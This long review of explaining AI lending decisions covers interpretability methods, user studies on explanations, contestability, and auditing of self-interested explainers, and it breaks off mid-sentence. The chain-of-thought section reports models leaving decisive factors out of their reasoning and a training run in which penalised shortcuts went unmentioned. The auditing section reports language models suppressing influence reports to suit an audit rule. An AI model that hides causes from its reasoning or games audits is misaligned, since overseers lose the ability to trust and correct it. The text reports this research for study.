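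Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were incomplete. In a typical case, the matrices only rearrange a fixed set of five evenly spaced points. A neuron that tracks those points carries information about the matrix, as the first study reported, and about where an object ends up, as the second reported. Each study identified a real property of the neurons but not how the neurons worked together.

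Wu and colleagues checked their own explanation with an unusually strict method called a compact proof. They turned the explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network without running it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. If the explanation is wrong or leaves too much out, the guarantee is worthless. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained. It ran in 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The explanation by Stander and colleagues gave no useful guarantee for any network, although this may partly reflect how Wu and colleagues translated it into a program.

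For about half the networks, even the new explanation provided no guarantee. Inspection showed that many of these networks work somewhat differently, although they too had the properties that the earlier studies reported. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, each of which has a single hidden layer and does one mathematical task.

They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used as evidence, but on a network for which that explanation could not be right. The results still favored the explanation. An explanation can therefore pass this kind of test and be wrong, which matters if an expert witness offers such a test as proof.

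### Scoring rival explanations

To choose between explanations like these, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Three of them have simple formulas:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(E)=P(x_T\mid E),\qquad \mathrm{DL}(E)=|E|_B,\qquad \mathrm{hv}(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

Accuracy is the probability of the observed data *x*ₜ if the explanation *E* is true. Description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation to someone with background knowledge *B*. The last formula subtracts a measure of complexity, *k*, from the logarithm of accuracy. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this score. Adding exceptions to rescue a bad explanation improves its accuracy, but each exception makes it more complex.

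In the loan example, suppose that 95 of 100 applicants fit the rule "deny if low income", while all 100 fit "deny if low income or missed payment". If the shorter rule is assigned a 95% chance of being right for each applicant, the logarithm of its accuracy is −28.6 bits, compared with 0 for the longer rule. The longer rule has 18 more characters, which add 144 bits to its length at eight bits each, so the shorter rule scores better. With 1,000 applicants in the same proportions, the shorter rule's accuracy term falls to −286 bits and the longer rule scores better.

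The lender's rule is the same in both cases, so the winning explanation depends on how much data the auditor collected and how the auditor counted complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the right measure of simplicity an open question. The other virtues they look for in an explanation include predicting new data and accounting for many observations at once. They consider compact proofs promising because they reward both accuracy and simplicity, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

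### How many mechanisms fit one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and its task was to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs was 1. There are several ways to do this. For example, a network can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it can check separately for the two cases in which one input is 1 and the other is 0.

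The researchers ran every possible part of the network with the rest deleted, and 85 parts did the task perfectly. These parts had 45,543 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, an average of 535.8 each. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations from both methods were incompatible with one another. When they widened the layers of such networks from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one.

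These totals somewhat exaggerate the problem. Running a part alone shows that it is enough for the task, but not that the full network relies on it, just as a low income can be enough for a denial that would have happened anyway. The totals also include parts that contain a smaller part that works equally well. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. They suggest that having several explanations may not matter if people want them only to predict or control what a network does.

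Language models provide similar evidence. Yavuz used questions that need an intermediate answer, such as France when getting from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. In each of three small models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the intermediate answer usually made the model prefer that answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Where copying the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it separately in three of ten cases for one model, seven of ten for another and seven of eight for the third. This happened less often when the model was confident, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results.

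Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that switching neurons off, a standard check, can wrongly suggest that they store information about a particular answer. Switching off 12 neurons reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons made almost no difference. But overwriting the original 12 with their values from other questions also made almost no difference, because those values hardly varied. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the answer depended on, with no sign of information about the particular city. In a lending model, switching off such a group might reverse a denial even though the neurons had responded to nothing in the applicant's file.

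Circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a sequence-copying task. They varied how common the copied items were and found circuits with different connections. But in every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared across most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections that appeared only in circuits for rare items also helped with common ones. They conclude that the search procedure finds one of many interchangeable sets of connections for a single computation.

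This makes the results of Méloux and colleagues less alarming for people who want to know what a model computes, though not for those who want to know which part was responsible. An auditor could at least ask whether a reported circuit is the only one that works. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a model's circuit for a task as non-unique if two different circuits both perform within a chosen tolerance of the full model. The non-uniqueness is stronger when the two circuits share fewer connections.

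### Matching a network to an algorithm

Much of this work uses a standard called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the network's internal state always has the effect the algorithm predicts. Suppose a researcher thinks a lending network first computes whether income is low and then combines the result with the payment record. The researcher runs the network on an applicant with no faults, overwrites the supposed "low income" part of its state with the value from a low-income applicant, and checks that the network now denies credit.

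A network may spread this information over many neurons, so the researcher first needs a translation from activations to the steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every algorithm matches every network that performs the task if researchers may use any translation. In one of their experiments, the task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another. With a flexible enough translation, an algorithm for this task perfectly matched even untrained language models with random settings.

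The match is more informative if researchers limit the translation to weighted sums of activations. With that limit, the match was nearly perfect only after training. But the limit assumes that networks store information this simply, and Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that they sometimes don't. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) agrees that without a limit every network implements every algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that causal abstraction gives only a yes or no, although some interpretations are better than others. An expert who told a court that a model "implements" a fair rule would therefore have to say which translations were allowed, much as an expert on Shapley values has to state the reference profile.

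### Written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, differs from a post-hoc explanation because the model usually produces it before the answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the words that follow, so the reasoning can affect the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the study of this reasoning outside mechanistic interpretability because it concerns the whole system, not only the network. Citing four studies from 2023 to 2025, they also say that models do not reliably describe the process behind their outputs.

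In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, including when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

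In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, which often changed the answer on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore go too far when they suggest treating written reasoning as a by-product that does not affect the answer. But reasoning that affects an answer can still leave out something else that affected it, and that omission may matter most to a refused applicant.

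Training can make omissions from written reasoning more common. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The reasoning alone would have suggested that the problem was going away. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to oversee the most advanced models, although no other method can yet fully replace it.

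### What an applicant or a court could use

An applicant with a low income and a missed payment would gain little from learning which one the network processed first, because she could dispute or fix the same two things either way. If several proposed circuits all reproduce the network's decisions, the differences between them are mostly irrelevant to her. The Court of Justice does not accept a detailed description of every step as an explanation, so even a perfect circuit diagram would need to be translated into plain language. The diagram would also cover only the network, while the bank's decision may depend on other software that sets a threshold or combines several scores.

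Evidence from inside a model could be more useful to a court investigating discrimination. Suppose a lender does not record ethnicity, but its network may infer it from names and postcodes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents something, and an expert could apply them here:

- The pattern carries information about applicants' ethnicity, so a separate program can predict ethnicity from it.
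- The network uses that information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- Copying the pattern from one applicant to another makes the network treat the second as if that person had the first one's ethnicity.

The last test is the most persuasive, because it connects the internal pattern to a change in the decision. The expert should also copy the pattern between applicants of the same ethnicity. If that changes the decisions just as much, the pattern's effect comes from something other than ethnicity. A positive result would still matter if the network had another route to the same decision, since the second route would not make the first harmless. Finding no effect would be weaker evidence, because the expert might have missed another route.

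Auditors can also look inside the model to decide which hypothetical applicants to test. If a model requires a higher credit score from one ethnic group but only in rare circumstances, random tests may never reveal it. An auditor who finds the neurons responsible can construct a few applications that fit those circumstances and run them through the model. A court could then rely on the resulting decisions without accepting the auditor's theory of how the network works.

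Written reasoning can also be useful evidence of why a model decided. If a lender's language model writes that an applicant's foreign name counted against him, the lender has a serious concern to address. If the reasoning mentions only his income, that is weak evidence that his name made no difference. An auditor can test this by running the model many times on the original file and on a copy with only the name changed. Repetition is necessary because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If the model refuses him clearly more often with the foreign name, the reasoning left out a cause of the decision.

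## Whether a correct explanation helps people understand

An auditor can run a lender's model thousands of times, but a refused applicant usually has only the explanation she receives. Even if it describes the model accurately, she may find nothing in it that she can use. Researchers who score explanations by their faithfulness mostly assume that more faithful explanations help people understand the model better, but few test this assumption with human users.

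The usual check is called forward simulation. Researchers show people some of a model's decisions with explanations, then ask them to predict what the model will decide in other cases. Participants don't have to judge whether those decisions are right. Somebody who has understood the lender's "or" rule, for example, should predict that the model will refuse an applicant with a good income and a missed payment.

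### Explanations with a known amount of error

Nobody knows exactly how wrong a real explanation of a complicated model is, which makes it hard to measure how much errors matter. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this problem by inventing the data and the "AI". They showed 200 people, all with university degrees, a series of curves and asked which of two classes the AI would choose for each. Every curve was a random zigzag of 200 points, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added across 30 of them. The zigzag had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so viewers could not tell which one determined the class.

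A heatmap on the curve, designed to look like a feature attribution, highlighted the part that determined the class. Participants still had to work out the class from the shape under the highlighting.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw heatmaps in exactly the right place. For the other three, the researchers moved the highlighting sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered. Everyone made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it. Someone guessing would be right about half the time.

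| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

People predicted clearly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 percentage points lower at 85%, but the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful fall between 70% and 55%, having decided beforehand that a meaningful fall would be at least ten points, or two more errors in 20 predictions.

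They take this to suggest a threshold between 70% and 100% correctness, below which further errors make no difference. A simpler interpretation is that accuracy fell steadily until people were almost guessing. At 70% correctness, average accuracy was only 4.4 points better than a coin toss, so it had no room to fall another ten points. Large errors could still do more harm than moderate ones in tasks where people start with higher accuracy.

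Participants' scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. Of the 51 participants shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmaps seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

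Only 12 of the 23 successful participants could say that the AI was detecting peaks and valleys. Nine named something else and two reported no pattern. These 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

People's own ratings did not reliably reflect what they had learned. In the group with fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 55% group, 37% still agreed, although their predictions were hardly better than chance. Ratings correlated consistently with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. A lender that asked customers whether its letters were clear would learn little about whether the customers understood the letters.

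Baer and colleagues acknowledge that prediction is only one part of understanding, that online participants may not have tried hard, and that real models and explanations are messier than the ones in the experiment. Because every group saw heatmaps, the experiment can't show whether bad heatmaps were worse than none.

The researchers also measured correctness by overlap with a region they had chosen, so their results may not apply to sufficiency, comprehensiveness and other measures that alter the input. Earlier image studies compared such measures with people's performance. According to Baer and colleagues, one of these studies, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link, and on some datasets people predicted worse with the more correct explanations. But the methods in that study also differed in how complicated their explanations looked, which could account for the result.

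### Confidence and the detection of errors

In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. Later experiments have had more mixed results. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 people a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. Each group of 25 saw something different alongside the answers.

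| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for the arguments than for the reasoning. The reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

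In 83% of cases, people rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning. But a different model had written the argument afterwards, knowing only the answer it had to defend.

An explanation can also raise people's confidence much more than their understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a language model's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a related one. Their predictions were right 61.4% of the time without the model's explanation of its first answer and 63.4% with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

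The researchers also tested other language models in place of the human participants. Explanations improved these models' predictions by about 15 to 30 points on average, depending on the model. When people and a model judged the same questions, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time. Testing explanations on a language model would be much cheaper than recruiting people, but a company that did so could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

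An interpretable model does not guarantee understanding either. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 42 people forecast bicycle rentals with the help of a model whose graphs showed how each feature affected its forecast. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made odd mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in high winds. Participants later answered about 48% of questions about the model's behaviour correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. On questions about where the model went badly wrong, they scored about 33%, compared with 17% for guessing. Participants had learned something about both, but because all of them saw the graphs, it is unclear how much the graphs helped.

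### Whether faithfulness is the wrong measure

Despite these results, it would be risky for researchers to ignore faithfulness and score explanations by what people learn from them. In the loan example, suppose the lender gives everyone only the simplified rule from earlier, that it refuses people with low incomes. The rule is right for 95% of applicants, so people who heard it would predict decisions about randomly chosen applicants very well, but it would still mislead the applicant with two faults.

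A tester could expose the problem by asking people what the lender would do if her income rose and nothing else changed. Forward simulation scores therefore depend heavily on which cases the tester chooses. When Hong and Roth replaced words such as "all" with "some" in the original question, people predicted the model's new answer correctly 82% of the time even without an explanation. When the new question changed an assumption behind the original one, they were right only 36% of the time without an explanation, worse than tossing a coin, and just 40% with one. Refused applicants also need to know what would happen under changed conditions, so a test made up of easy cases would provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps them.

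People can also predict a model well without any explanation. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms to 1,250 people, then asked them which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. People did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar idea and applied it as they would have. If any of these conditions failed, their accuracy was close to chance, even when the algorithm was as simple as a word count.

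Someone might guess without an explanation that a lender refuses people with bad credit records, and be right most of the time. So to show that an explanation helped, researchers need to compare people who saw it with people who didn't. Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves partly so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

Faithfulness is therefore neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for predicting a model. A reasonable degree of it does seem necessary when people have no other source of information, since hardly anyone discovered the rule from heatmaps that were 55% or 70% correct. But even with perfect heatmaps, more than half of people failed to predict well. An explanation has to be accurate about whatever people will rely on, and they have to draw the right conclusion from it. A faithfulness score measures only the accuracy, so among explanations that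 are all fairly accurate, it will probably be weakly related to understanding.

Requiring faithfulness also makes sense whatever user studies find, because someone who has learned a false account of a model has misunderstood it, however clear the account was. Evaluators can reasonably reject explanations that fall below some standard of faithfulness and then test the rest on people, but they have much less reason to assume that a method that scores a few points higher on faithfulness will help people more.

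### Measuring the ability to challenge a decision

The legal aim is for people to understand a decision well enough to contest it, which forward simulation doesn't measure directly. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with a good income because her file wrongly shows a missed payment. If the letter mentions the missed payment, she can check her bank statements and object, even if she couldn't predict the lender's decision about anyone else. If she instead knew the lender's whole rule but not what was in her file, she could make perfect predictions and never discover the mistake.

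Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and require only enough to trigger a review.

To apply their definition, researchers could give people a set of refusals with explanations, where some refusals contain a known error, such as a wrong entry in the file or the use of a forbidden feature. They would count how often people identify the error clearly enough for a reviewer to act on it. The set should also include sound refusals, because an explanation that merely made people suspicious would lead them to object to everything. A comparison group would receive the same refusals without explanations.

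This test could favour different explanations from those that forward simulation favours. Huang and Grote point out that most features that people can change, such as work experience, are not ones that employers must ignore, such as race. In their example, Kenji would have got a job if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The first fact would help him plan, but only the second gives him grounds for a complaint.

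Changing a single forbidden feature may not reveal discrimination either. A model might reject a non-white woman who would also have been rejected as a white woman or a non-white man, but accepted as a white man. With five yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. Huang and Grote suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

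No published experiment appears to have measured whether explanations help people challenge wrong refusals. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) attributes the neglect of contestability to its lack of a clear formal definition.

*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) reports the closest experiment, which tested whether people notice discrimination. The researchers built a model that predicted Black men would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass, then showed eight of its predictions to 83 people. One group saw little more than each candidate's profile and the prediction. Another also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw graphs and similar candidates as well. All the extra information was true, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

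People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. Nobody correctly described how the model worked. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people reported a problem involving race or gender, and smaller shares did so in the groups that saw more. True information can therefore make a reason to complain harder to notice. But no group was told plainly that the model relied on race and gender, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a faithful explanation.

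People did better when researchers gave them a tool for finding bias. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 35 job seekers and 35 human resources employees to examine a job-matching system through a dashboard of fairness measures. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, although the median score on a test of their understanding of the dashboard and its measures was only 43%. This suggests people may be able to find a problem without fully understanding the evidence for it. However, they were looking for patterns across thousands of invented candidates, which do not show that any particular refusal was wrong.

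Many people would take a refusal to an adviser, and Huang and Grote's definition allows for expert help. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* describes an interface, designed with social counsellors, for contesting the results of a system that detects welfare fraud. The researchers found that explanations could help counsellors find reasons to contest a result, but they did not run a controlled comparison. Advisers would also need explanations they can follow. Legal experts who were shown sample explanations for *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what the GDPR requires, generally found them hard to understand.

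## Whether a standard holds when the explainer has an interest in the answer

In most of those experiments, the researchers supplied the explanations and had nothing to gain from what people concluded. But an applicant who is refused a loan gets her explanation from the lender, which has an interest in avoiding a lawsuit. Bordt and colleagues think this difference determines whether post-hoc explanations can achieve their legal purpose.

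In a cooperative setting such as debugging, a developer who gets four different attributions for one output can investigate each and keep whichever leads to a fault. In an adversarial setting, a bank with the same four attributions can send the customer the one hardest to contest.

### The argument from conflicting interests

Bordt and colleagues claim that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so several explanations are defensible. The bank chooses the method, its settings and the reference data, so it can choose which of these explanations to give. An outsider can at best check that the explanation is consistent with the bank's decisions. An examiner who is allowed to run the model can check more, but could also test the decisions directly and so wouldn't need the bank's explanation.

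They conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims in adversarial settings. To leave the bank no discretion, the law would have to ban black-box models.

Their demonstrations use small public datasets and standard software:

| Data | What varied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US census records, 12 features | The method: two forms of SHAP, LIME, and an attribution based on counterfactuals | For one person, SHAP gave age a large share, while the counterfactual method ranked capital gains first |
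| German credit records, 20 features | Only the choice of counterfactual | Each person had more than 100 |
| German credit records | The model: boosted trees or logistic regression | For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the trees also worked for the regression |
| Diabetes patients, 10 features | The model: linear regression or a random forest, which agreed on 94% of predictions | The SHAP values differed even for a patient on whom the models agreed |
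| Invented data with two groups of people | The reference data: one group or everybody | Almost all of the attribution moved from one feature to the other |

These examples show that the choices exist, but not how often a bank could exploit them. In some, only the method or the reference data changed, so all the answers may be true, as in the loan example. In others, the model changed, and the explanations ought to differ because two models can reach the same decision in different ways. A regulator could fairly easily prescribe which method a bank uses, but it is much harder to prescribe the model.

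A bank could make all of these choices without breaking any rule. It could also deceive deliberately. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a model can discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator can set the method and the reference profile before anyone applies for a loan. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* formalizes this idea. A provider's specification consists of the models and methods it uses and its criterion for ranking the results. A counterfactual is cherry-picked if another candidate ranks higher under that specification.

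In the paper's example, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of the five changes that would have led to approval:

| Change | Number of features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €28,000, and being male | 2 | 1.044 |
| An income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

The lender has to reveal that the applicant's sex made a difference if the criterion is the fewest changes, but can properly leave that out if the criterion is the shortest distance, with each feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both criteria are standard, so a lender that chooses its criterion after seeing the candidate explanations can defend either answer.

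An auditor is unlikely to detect cherry-picking afterwards, even with full access to the procedure. The usual quality scores measure how close, realistic and simple a counterfactual is, and the paper found that switching between reasonable settings often affected these scores more than cherry-picking did. The paper therefore recommends standard, reproducible procedures over attempts at detection.

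Once the specification is fixed, mathematics can remove some of the explainer's remaining discretion. *Verified SHAP* (2026) provides guaranteed bounds on the exact Shapley values of a neural network, so an auditor could reject a reported value that falls outside them. The guarantee applies only after somebody has decided how to fill in missing features, which the paper calls a central question.

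The reply works against a bank that picks its explanation case by case, but it does less to constrain the bank's choice of model. On breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found many counterfactuals that changed a single feature when the model was a linear regression, and none when it was a random forest with a similarly low error rate. A bank that knew the specification could compare several equally accurate models and adopt the one whose explanations suited it best. A regulator would struggle to object, because none of those models is uniquely correct.

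### What outsiders can check

Refused applicants could pool their letters, perhaps through a consumer organisation, and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how many letters the applicants would need.

They treat an explanation of the decision about person *x* as a region *R*ₓ of similar people and a simple rule *g*ₓ that is supposed to match the model *f* within it. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

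$$L(x)=P\bigl(g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\bigm|\,x'\in R_x\bigr)$$

The auditor sees a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and has to estimate how many explanations have an error above some threshold *γ*. What matters most is the locality *λ*, the share of the population that falls within the smallest region. If the sample is much smaller than 1/*λ*, then for any auditing procedure there is some model and set of explanations that it will misjudge at least a third of the time. An auditor can succeed with a sample of roughly

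$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are the margins of error the auditor accepts, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms.

Such an audit could quickly test the lender in the loan example if its explanation covered many applicants. Suppose the lender tells people that a missed payment guarantees refusal. In the population described earlier, 10% of applicants have missed a payment, so 1,000 letters would include about 100 of them. If the claim were false for 5% of those applicants, the chance of finding no exception among the 100 would be only 0.6%. But if the lender's explanation covers one applicant in a million, a sample of 100,000 letters will probably include nobody else to whom it applies.

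Explanations of complicated models tend to be of the second kind. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an artificial population in which, for some people, any explanation based on a weighted sum of features either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or applies to a region containing at most 3^(1−*d*) of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

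The lower limit describes the worst case, and a real lender's explanations might be easier to audit. The results also exclude Shapley values, which don't specify a region where they apply. Even so, the results support Bordt and colleagues on what outsiders can learn, though broad claims are much easier to check than narrow ones. A regulator could therefore require lenders to state rules that cover many people, wherever their models have such rules. For everything else, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg see no alternative to giving an auditor more access to the model.

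### Giving auditors access

Such access is realistic, since data protection authorities can already demand information from companies and courts can examine trade secrets in private. Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and look for discrimination directly, using data she chooses.

Disregarding an interested party's explanations may waste useful information. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a particular feature ever affects a hidden model's decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of people who differ only in that feature until a pair gets different decisions. If the model is a weighted sum with a cut-off, the auditor needs only one truthful counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to a person's features that would reach the cut-off.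 That change alters every feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature that stays the same has a weight of zero.

The result holds for straight-line distance. If the lender instead minimised the number of features changed, it could report a change in income alone even if the model also gave weight to postcode, and the auditor would learn nothing about postcode.

For decision trees, the explanation was the list of tests that the tree applied to a person. On data about credit card defaults, an auditor who used these lists needed 54 queries on average to discover that a tree with 1,030 nodes used the customer's sex, while an auditor who used random pairs needed 905.

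All of this assumes that the provider tells the truth. If it might be lying, checking its explanations can take more cases than they save. Suppose a lender claims that a certain percentage of people in some group get the same decision. By the formula in *XAudit*, an auditor needs about 18,400 cases to measure that percentage to within one point with 95% confidence. Without explanations, the auditor needs only about 300 random pairs to detect, at the same confidence, a feature that changes the decision for 1% of pairs. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri therefore advise auditors to do without explanations when the provider is likely to be lying. Bordt and colleagues give the same advice.

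But an applicant may still need an explanation that an examiner doesn't. A test for discrimination won't show her that her file wrongly lists a missed payment. She needs the lender to tell her that a missed payment counted against her. An examiner with access to the model can make that explanation more trustworthy by confirming it, running the model on her file with the payment corrected and, if the file has other faults, with those corrected too.

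Examiners can't check every statement, so they also need a way to choose which ones to check. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the natural choice is a bad one. In the paper's set-up, a language model reports how strongly each factor influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The true influence is the probability that replacing the factor would change the answer. An auditor estimates this probability for some factors by making a few replacements, and the penalty is the squared difference between the report and the estimate.

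Suppose there are two factors, each with a true influence of 0.5, and the auditor can check only one of them, with three replacements. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.083, because three replacements never give exactly one half. If the auditor is more likely to check factors with a high reported influence, a report of zero for both avoids any check or penalty. If the auditor picks a factor at random, the same false report has an expected penalty of 0.333, so the explainer does better by reporting honestly.

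Auditors can still concentrate on the factors that look important, as long as they choose some checks at random. In this example, honesty is better than silence once more than a quarter of the checks are random. With 30 replacements per check, the estimates are more accurate, and about 3% of the checks need to be random.

Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial language models a choice between honest and suppressed reports, with the payoffs stated. The models switched almost every time the audit rule changed. Lenders have more at stake than a small penalty for noise, so they are probably even more likely to adapt their reports to the audit rule. If an inspector examines only the features that lenders admit to using, lenders have a reason not to disclose that they use postcode.

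### Proving that the lender followed the procedure

An auditor who queries a lender's model has to trust that the answers come from the model the lender uses on customers. If they all come from a different model, no number of queries will reveal the switch. One remedy is to have a trusted third party hold the model. Another is cryptography, which *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses in a system that also keeps the model secret.

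The bank first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. Later, it sends each customer the decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The customer's computer uses the proof to check that the bank ran the agreed procedure on the committed model, and the proof discloses nothing else about the weights. LIME relies on random samples, so the bank and the customer each contribute a random number to prevent either from controlling the draw.

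The tests used three standard datasets, two of them about credit, and neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons. A proof for ordinary LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and filled 13 kilobytes. These networks are tiny, and proofs for a large model would take much longer. Still, the customer can check a proof with little computation, and without an expert or access to the model.

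The proof establishes that the bank followed the procedure, not that the procedure is any good. A similar proof could certify Shapley values, but they still wouldn't tell the loan applicant what she has to fix. The system also can't stop a bank from training a model to have innocuous explanations. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues point out that preventing this would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model.

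### Choosing what the explanation must show

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents an economic model in which a lender wants accurate predictions of repayment, while a regulator also cares about something else, such as the gap in average scores between ethnic groups. The regulator can't take in the lender's whole model, so it sees only a summary, a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few features.

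The regulator can either ban every model that the summary doesn't fully describe, or allow complex models and dictate what the summary must look like. Under the second option, the lender complies in the parts of the model that the summary describes and pursues its own aims in the rest.

Let *f*_L be the predictions the lender would ideally make and *f*_R those the regulator would prefer. The second option is better for the regulator if and only if

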